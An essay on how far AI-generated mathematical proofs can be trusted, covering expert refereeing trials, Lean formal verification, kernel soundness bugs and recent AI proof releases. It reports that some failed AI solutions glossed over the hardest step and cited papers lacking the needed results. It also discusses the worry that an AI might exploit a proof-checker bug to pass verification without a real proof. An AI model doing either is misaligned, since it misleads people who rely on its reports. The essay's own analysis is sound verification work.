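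At that step, the proof required that certain expressions never take square values. The manuscript argued only that they were not squares as polynomials, which is a weaker claim. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square. To write the step in Lean, Fukui had to state the missing claim separately. Lean confirmed that the theorem follows if that claim is true, so anyone who takes up the problem can start from there instead of from the beginning.

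The reviewer's forecast took little time, and the formalisation took months. Both were reasonable, but only the formalisation was evidence about this particular argument. Tao notes that mathematicians with public email addresses receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Predictions based on such a poor record fail when a correct proof arrives, and the same reasoning would have counted against Alpöge's correct proof.

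Some readers rate a piece of work lower just because they believe a machine wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions, labelled as written by a doctor, an AI system, or both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved. The quality of the advice can't explain this difference, because only the label varied.

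In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people think it less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". A reader who trusts every AI answer less by the same amount is no better at telling the good ones from the bad. The participants were members of the public judging short texts, so specialists reading proofs might behave differently.

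### What expert referees found

Reading a whole answer to look for errors is quite different from approving or dismissing it. The best evidence of what experts find when they read this way comes from the First Proof trial, which tested four AI systems on ten unpublished problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The organisers ran the systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours, and obtained 39 solutions. They recruited thirty specialists as referees, and at least two read each solution without knowing which system had produced it.

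The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organisers told them to treat an error as minor only if they would trust a competent specialist's correction without checking it. A correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below "minor revisions", so poor writing alone could not make it fail.

Four systems together solved seven out of ten problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this combined total isn't a 70 per cent score for any of them. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the system of that name, which combines several models, passed on six problems at about $350 each. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12, and the model passed on four. One solution, to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, took a different route from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial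 progress on one of the problems, in metric geometry.

The failed solutions often covered the routine parts in great detail but skimmed over the hardest step, sometimes with the claim that it followed from "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the needed results. These false citations partly support Tanswell and Berg, because they are an odd mistake for a specialist to make. But many of the gaps were where an experienced referee would look first, so the errors were more predictable than Tanswell and Berg suggest. Someone who read a few paragraphs at random would mostly have found careful mathematics, and might have approved a proof missing its main idea.

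*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz received a pass on each of the same ten problems, including the metric geometry problem. Nine of those passes rest on the verdicts of other models, and the tenth is for a partial result. The proofs may be correct, but the ten passes can't be compared with seven from referees until specialists read the proofs or a computer checks every step.

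First Proof ran a third batch in October 2026, with new problems, five systems and negative marks for incorrect solutions. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, solved seven. Every solution from a system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, contained major errors. Knowing only that a machine wrote a proof is therefore very little help in judging whether it is right, because accuracy varied so widely between systems on the same problems.

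The referees in this round marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) had planned, and the three marks did not always agree. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, although nine of its ten solutions were correct. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten had adequate citations. A referee who judged by presentation would have rejected some correct solutions as well as accepting some incorrect ones.

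Expert review also has limits. The referees sometimes disagreed. When *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second batch into a test for proof-checking programs, it left out one error-prone system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 19 of the 39. First Proof also used problems whose answers were already known, and Tanswell and Berg point out that this makes checking much easier. A referee checking an AI proof of an open problem has no human solution to compare it with and may not know whether the statement is true.

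There are also too few referees. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. First Proof needed thirty specialists to referee 39 solutions, so at the same rate this release would need nearly three hundred. OpenAI also supplied a complete Lean proof for 42 per cent of the results.

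## Checking a proof by machine, and what must still be trusted

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, human referees were unable to check one completely. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data, and the *Annals of Mathematics* asked twelve referees to review it. After four years the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations.

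The journal published the proof anyway. Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck, a project to rewrite all of it as a formal proof. He expected this to take about twenty years, but he and some twenty collaborators finished in eleven, in August 2014. They used two programs, HOL Light and Isabelle, that do much the same job as Lean. The referees' 99 per cent certainty had been an impression, and they had no energy left to check further. Flyspeck replaced it with a calculation that anyone with the files could repeat.

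### What goes into Lean and what comes out

To have Lean check a theorem, someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review. The check then has three stages:

1. Lean's front end translates the file into a much more explicit internal language. Small programs called tactics fill in routine steps that the author left out.
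2. Lean passes the result to the kernel, a small program that tests each step against fixed rules and accepts or rejects it.
3. If the kernel accepts every step, Lean records the statement as a theorem. On request, it also lists the axioms on which the proof depends.

Lean can check a proof that if n is even, then n × n is even. In Mathlib, n is even if there is a number k such that n = k + k, so a proof that n is even has to supply a k and show that the equation holds. Lean treats a proof of the whole theorem as a procedure for turning any proof that n is even into a proof that n × n is even. The procedure here takes k and supplies k × n. The kernel then has to check that n × n = (k × n) + (k × n). Replacing the first n with k + k gives (k + k) × n, which equals (k × n) + (k × n) by the distributive law. If the proof supplied k × k instead, the equation would not follow, and the kernel would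 reject the proof.

Every proof has to pass the kernel, whether it came from a person, a tactic that may have a bug, or a language model that may have guessed. The kernel also checks routine steps as strictly as hard ones, which is useful for AI proofs because they can contain errors where no specialist would think to look.

If a translator gets a step of a proof wrong, Lean's kernel rejects it. But the Lean reference manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, not that it is the statement its author intended. So Granville's doubt that a Lean check is in some ways only as good as its translators is right about the statement, though too pessimistic about the proof itself.

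### Does the statement say what it should?

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. The first is about statement fidelity, or whether the formal statement means the same as the informal claim.

Buzzard gives two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement in the code is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean compiles the code without an error because the statement is meaningful, even though it is false.

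This mistake is fairly safe, since anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail and look for the reason. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had required n to be at least 3 and mistakenly also at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's equation.

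A competent reader can spot such slips in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. These include definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which don't belong to any of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it.

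This argument sounds circular, but it is reasonable within limits. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. The argument doesn't rule out a list that is too broad, such as one with an entry that covers every group. It also doesn't help with open problems. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and there is no proof to test them against.

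Even a short statement can rest on a definition with an odd feature. The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum settles to a finite value, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers s. At s = 1 the sum grows without limit and the function has no value. But a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the way Mathlib builds zeta happens to give it the value (γ − log 4π)/2 at 1, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

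Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, described in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), explicitly excludes s = 1. Mathlib happens to give zeta a value of about −0.98 there, which is not 0, so the exclusion makes no difference, but it means a reader doesn't have to know the value. If the value had been 0 and nobody had excluded s = 1, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. A sceptic who wants to avoid zeta could ask for a proof of Lagarias's equivalent inequality about divisors.

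### Does the code compile?

Compiling the code means running all of it through Lean, which takes seconds for a short proof. But Anthropic has used AI to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, and asked Buzzard to look at it. He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

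Buzzard's caution was right, and the episode also shows that independent checking can become expensive. If only a few organisations can afford to compile a proof, everyone else has to trust them about the result. Mathlib is about 2.5 million lines long, but Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, mentions one recent project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. As de Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the current method of rechecking proofs with outside programs doesn't scale to that size.

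### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving the theorem its author claims it proves. In April 2025 someone posted a supposed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the Lean community's discussion forum, and Loeffler (2025) listed what was wrong with it. The code defined a statement but didn't prove it. The statement was also wrong, because it said that certain numbers on Riemann's line are zeros of the zeta function but didn't say that there are no others. The author had also assumed the hard parts as axioms. When the author pointed out that the code never used "sorry", the word Lean programmers can write in place of a missing proof, Loeffler answered that "axioms are cheating just as much".

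People can catch much of this by asking Lean to list the axioms. Nearly all of Mathlib needs at most three:

- Two claims that imply each other count as the same claim.
- It is possible to choose a member from any collection that isn't empty.
- When mathematicians decide to treat related objects as one, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4, those objects become equal.

Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also tells authors to make sure that Lean compiles the file containing the main theorem.

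In a large body of code, someone could also have changed what a familiar word means. A program called comparator guards against this. A person who doesn't trust the code writes a separate short file that contains only the statement and takes its definitions from Mathlib. Comparator then tests whether the theorem proved in the code is exactly the one in the short file. The Lean manual recommends this for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

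Even when a Lean proof establishes the right statement, the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. OpenAI announced in 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof released with the result doesn't correspond to the written one. In such a case the Lean check supports the theorem but not the steps in the paper, so anyone who borrows a lemma from the paper still has to check it.

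### Can the kernel be wrong?

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. The serious ones are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of something false. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so one such bug could in principle yield a "proof" of any statement.

According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people had found very few such bugs in Lean over many years, but the number found spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect the procedure recommended for suspect proofs, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). Later that month Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The disproof depended on another bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan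 isolated and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes it to a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Some people worried that an AI system might look for a bug in the proof checker instead of a proof. Breitner says he has not seen one do so without being asked. The worry still justifies caution, because training rewards a system for passing the check, and it can pass by exploiting a bug.

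Lean's developers had long advised people to recheck important proofs with a second kernel that someone else had written. The arithmetic is simple:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

Suppose that each of two kernels misses one bad proof in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, the second also misses one in 1,000 of the bad proofs that got past the first, so both miss only one in a million. But if the second shares half of the first one's faults, it misses half of those proofs, and the pair misses one in 2,000, only half the rate of one kernel alone. Two kernels give most of the possible benefit only if the overlap is tiny. Even if the second misses just one in a hundred of the bad proofs that got past the first, the pair misses one in 100,000, ten times the rate for unrelated faults.

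The Collatz case shows both possibilities. A kernel called lean4lean had the same bug as the official one, because its author had copied the relevant part of the design. Chris Bailey wrote another kernel, nanoda, independently and in a different programming language, and it did not have this bug. But an out-of-date copy of nanoda still accepted the false proof because of a separate bug, which its developers had already fixed. So even kernels with unrelated bugs can accept the same false proof. The figure of one in a million applies to bad proofs that arise by accident, and is of little use for judging a proof that a person or system has designed to get past both kernels. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

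Lean's developers responded by including four more kernels with Lean and a command that runs a proof through all of them. The four are nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron, that have formal proofs of their own. Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless ordinary set theory contains one. Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, closely supervised this work. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in the software for both languages.

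Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, so con-leche's guarantee depends partly on the official kernel. This would do harm only if the official kernel had accepted a faulty proof and that proof concealed a real error in con-leche, which is much less likely than a bug in an ordinary program.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

Buzzard wrote his questions partly because of OpenAI's release of 722 papers with results on 372 problems. The company soon withdrew three of the papers because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A formal proof would have exposed the error before publication, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

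Other papers in the release also depend on each other. In one, OpenAI's model shows that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof relies on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. A mistake in either would invalidate this proof, so the release contains fewer independent results than papers.

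It is hard to say how many of the papers come with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives no totals, and says only that the company is sharing formal versions of "many of the proofs" and will add more over time. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues gave a figure of 42 per cent for complete Lean proofs. A month later Buzzard wrote that around 45 per cent of the papers had some Lean code, and in the same post he counted 290 theorems with code. If these figures all refer to papers, they are close, because 42 per cent of 722 is about 303 and 45 per cent is about 325. If Leech and colleagues meant 42 per cent of the 372 problems, their figure is only about 156. The totals also depend on the date and on whether incomplete code counts. On most of these readings, fewer than half of the papers had any formal support.

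A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result, so a reader who knows only that the code exists could easily be misled. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive, rather than the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

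For others, it is easy to judge whether the formal statement matches the written theorem. One of the papers proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis at the time. The written proof has 199 pages, but according to Leech and colleagues the formal statement has only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. Anyone who knows Lean and some number theory can read it. Outsiders have also rerun the check.

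In November Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet answered all four questions, though he had no reason to think any would fail. The papers with no Lean code offer less reassurance. OpenAI acknowledges in its own notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A strong check matters more when a model attempts many problems. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 and failed on roughly 3,600. If each failure produced a plausible but wrong proof, and a quick reading missed one in a hundred of these, about 36 wrong proofs would join the 372 results. A check that missed only one in 10,000 would probably let none through.

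### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, his questions applied to a much more famous proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He had guided Claude through months of work, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

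The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 175,187 files, more than a referee could read in a lifetime. Computers could check whether it was correct without anyone reading it, and people started running these checks within hours. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results as they came in, and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files had compiled without errors by the afternoon. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms. Several kernels had finished checking it by that evening.

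| Kernel | Relation to the official kernel | Result by the evening of 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The original | Accepted every file; a second run, on an exported copy of the proof, was unfinished |
| nanoda | Written separately, in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Partly copied from it | Accepted every file, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
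| con-leche | New, with a formal proof of reliability | Accepted the exported proof in just over three minutes |
| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | An older version couldn't process one definition, so it gave no verdict |

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and answered Buzzard's questions one by one. The proof uses Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted before the proof existed. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Volunteers had written a short file that contains this statement and imports only Mathlib, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of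 people had compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the exported proof. By then the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several others had accepted the exported proof. They checked a copy that contains only data, so no hidden program in Alpöge's code could have interfered with them.

Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Claude had a systematic blind spot about Lean, the same error could therefore appear in the proof and in the tools that checked it. But the official kernel and nanoda, which are older programs written by other people, gave the same result. Sutherland also published the files with instructions, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work without using Claude. These checks are independent in that none of them requires trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or its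 model.

On 25 November a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, less than half of one per cent of the original length. It will compile on far more computers than the original, and a determined person could read it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. The checks also confirmed the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

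On the same day as Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a very different proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft in ordinary mathematical prose, without AI. Vakil had planned to publish it a year later, and his colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

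Those reports do not settle the matter, since a model can be wrong about a gap, and specialists will have to check each one. Masullo may also be able to repair the draft. Even so, experts spent months on the proof that people could read without reaching a secure verdict, while the proof no one could read had one in about a day. Readers can understand an argument by following its plan and still miss a gap, as Kempe's readers did.

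### What remains on trust

After all these checks, someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of Alpöge's proof is still trusting several things.

- **The axioms.** A kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, and it can't show that the axioms are consistent. The guarantee for con-leche assumes that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. Frege's system looked safe too, until Russell wrote to him. But set theory has survived more than a century of use by people who would have been delighted to find a contradiction, and if it failed, most of mathematics would be in trouble along with this proof.
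- **The programs and machines.** Kernels depend on compilers and processors, which can have faults. Several kernels in different languages, run by different people on different computers, make it very unlikely that the same fault affected every run.
- **The reports.** Most people will never run a kernel. They trust Sutherland and the others who did. It helps that dozens of people obtained the same file and that anyone can catch a false report by repeating the check.
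- **The definitions.** No kernel can tell whether Mathlib's zeta function is the one Riemann had in mind. People have to read the definition and compare it with what mathematicians mean.

Nanoda and con-leche both read the output of the program that exported the proof, so a fault in that program could affect both. But if they accept the output, it is a valid proof of whatever statement it contains, so the fault could do harm only by changing the statement. Lean4lean and the official kernel had also checked the compiled files directly.

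That leaves the definitions as the weakest point of most AI proofs, though some are much weaker than others. For the Riemann hypothesis they are short, and experts settled them before anyone had a proof to defend. Axiom's classification theorem depends on thousands of lines that perhaps nobody has read closely. Formal proofs about software have the same problem on a larger scale. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The kernel checked about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the result rests on about 26,000 lines that people must take on trust, which describe what "secure" means and how a processor carries out its instructions. A kernel can't check that these descriptions are right, so people have to read them. That is 250 times less work than reading the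 whole proof, but still as much reading as a book.

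## Whether mathematics needs a community once a machine has checked the proof

If a kernel can check a proof and people only have to read the definitions, it isn't obvious what else the mathematical community is for. Mathematicians and computer scientists argued about this long before AI systems could prove anything, and two of their essays still shape the debate.

### Two older arguments

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process and not from formal derivation. In their account, a mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard and then circulates a draft. If the result is interesting, other people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work, so a mistake has many chances to be found.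 They were criticizing program verification, the attempt to prove that computer programs meet their specifications. Such proofs are so long and dull that nobody would read or teach them, so they expected that nobody would have good reason to believe them.

Mathematicians reach agreement partly because they share a standard that they can all apply. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) points out that anyone can in principle ask an author to spell out an argument until each step is plainly an application of the accepted axioms and rules. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced that the usual axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Hardly anyone was inclined to believe him, and when a critic pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, Nelson readily accepted the criticism and withdrew the claim. The exchange was social, but it ended quickly because both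 sides could see that the step was wrong.

The American geometer William Thurston cared more about understanding than about confidence in proofs. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the measure of mathematicians' success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to know *why* the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. As a young man, Thurston had proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so fast and in papers so hard to follow that other mathematicians started to leave the subject. He came to think that this work, though correct, had done the field little good.

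### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that puts both essays to the test. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is any outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in velocity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about these equations. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force that starts smooth stays smooth forever. C and D say that the motion can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

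OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, but a vortex inside it shrinks, stretches and spins faster until the speed becomes infinite. Very large terms in the equation cancel almost exactly, so the force stays smooth. The speed grows at least in proportion to (1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2) as the time t approaches 1, where δ is a small positive number. Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, this bound rises slightly more than tenfold.

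About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean. The prose version has 166 pages and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. Soon afterwards, Gamburd (2026) noted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that no human had publicly reported reading the whole text.

The proof drew on earlier human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, working in Madrid, had learned to build singular flows from an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough for the Clay problem. The AI systems found a way to keep the combined force smooth.

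### Who checks the definitions

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 essay, returned to their argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI's much larger release in October. They make three objections to machine-checked proofs. Two of them, about definitions and about software, concern whether the results are correct. The third, about usefulness, would apply even if every result were correct.

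DeMillo and Lipton argue that a model can get a definition wrong when it writes in Lean, and then give a flawless proof of the wrong statement. They compare this to an example that the philosopher Imre Lakatos made famous. In 1750 Leonhard Euler believed that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a square picture frame made from four pieces with slanted joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0, and a cube with a cubic hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler was thinking of solids without holes or hollows, and mathematicians took about a century to work out a definition that excluded the others.

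Euler's mistake would have done no harm in Lean. If "polyhedron" meant any solid with flat faces, nobody could prove the formula, because the picture frame is a counterexample. If the definition were too narrow and allowed only solids without dents or holes, the kernel would accept a proof of the formula, but nobody would have a reason to think about picture frames. The mathematicians who did think about them found a more general theorem. For a solid with g holes through it and no hollows, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, provided that no face has a hole in it. Without that theorem, mathematicians would still have a true result, but they would understand less about polyhedra.

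The Navier–Stokes statement is easier to inspect than most, because Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description for Clay long before anyone had a proof, and it needs little beyond calculus. Gamburd prints the Lean statement of D. The statement is that for every positive viscosity there are a velocity, a pressure and a force with certain properties, and that no smooth solution with that force lasts for ever. The last part is necessary because the same force might otherwise also allow a second, well-behaved flow. A reader still has to look up the "certain properties".

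Clay's decision to allow a force is more debatable, because a proof of C doesn't show whether a fluid can break down without one. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the OpenAI result doesn't settle the unforced statements, so A and C could both be true. Checking a proof with a kernel could not have shown Clay which question mathematicians most wanted to answer.

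### Who checks the checker

DeMillo and Lipton's second objection is that a proof checker is also software. Someone who believes a Lean-checked result, they write, has to trust the model's reasoning, its translation of that reasoning into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler can add code to a program without leaving any trace in the program's source code. They also cite the bugs found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026.

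DeMillo and Lipton list too many things to trust. Once people have agreed on the statement, nobody has to trust the model's reasoning or its translation of the steps, because the kernel rejects a proof if either goes wrong. Thompson's attack is a good reason not to depend on one compiler, and kernels written in different programming languages reduce that dependence. In the Collatz case, nanoda's bug was separate from the official kernel's, so DeMillo and Lipton are also wrong to blame its failure on blind spots the two shared.

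A better argument is that when thousands of theorems depend on one library, a single false result in it could support a "proof" of anything. However, few kinds of mistake could have this effect. A bad definition makes theorems irrelevant without making them contradict each other, and anyone can find a false axiom by having Lean list the axioms. The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel, and after fixing one, people can recheck the whole library. Mathematicians had no comparable way to recheck everything that relied on Voevodsky's faulty lemma.

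Programmers have tested the 1979 prediction. CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as the originals should. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr fed random programs to many compilers and found more than 325 unknown bugs. They used about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no wrong output from the parts that the proof covers, but did find errors in other parts. Few of CompCert's users have probably read its proof, but they have good reason to believe it.

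### What an unread proof is good for

DeMillo and Lipton's third objection is much harder to answer. They say that even if the definitions are right and the software is perfect, the Lean check gives people one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They think a proof is effectively useless if a graduate student can't take a new idea from it.

Knowing only that a theorem is true can be useful when other people have already worked out what follows from it. Many theorems begin "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true". One of them concerns a test that every prime number passes, but that a composite number can also pass for some choices of an auxiliary number called the base. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that, if the hypothesis is true, every odd composite number n fails for some base below 2(ln n)². For a number with 100 digits, that means trying at most about 106,000 bases, and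 a number that passes for all of them must be prime. Since November 2026, when kernels accepted a proof of the hypothesis, mathematicians have been able to drop the "if" without reading the proof. The gain is modest, because there were already other ways to prove that a number is prime. DeMillo and Lipton are right that a theorem with an "if" stays valid whatever happens to the conjecture, but nobody can rely on its conclusion until someone proves the conjecture.

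When nobody doubts a theorem, a machine's confirmation that it is correct is worth almost nothing. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team that was already writing its own formal version of one of these results tried to clean up the AI-generated code, found this more trouble than it was worth and threw the code away. The Navier–Stokes theorem was different because people did doubt it. Avigad and colleagues wrote in October that little doubt seemed to remain that the result was correct, even though the written proof was "mostly incomprehensible".

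Within weeks of the announcement, Lei and Ren (2026) published a readable account of the vortex at the centre of the construction, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, for which they claimed "no original mathematical contribution". By itself, the vortex doesn't satisfy the equations with a smooth force. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) explains how rapid oscillations around the vortex correct this.

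On 27 November, Lei and Ren (2026) went further and gave a complete proof of their own in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. OpenAI's construction corrects the flow repeatedly, leaving a smaller error each time. Lei and Ren instead find the corrections for each range of scales by solving a single equation. They also remove several stages of the original vortex. They credit OpenAI's text with two of their main ideas, including a way to change the vortex in one place without disturbing it elsewhere.

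People are also learning what the breakdown depends on. Lei and Ren mention a theorem of Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol that a shrinking vortex core stays regular under certain conditions if the force is analytic in space. An analytic function's derivatives at one point determine it everywhere nearby. Lei and Ren's force is smooth but not analytic, because all its derivatives go to zero at the point of breakdown even though the force isn't zero nearby.

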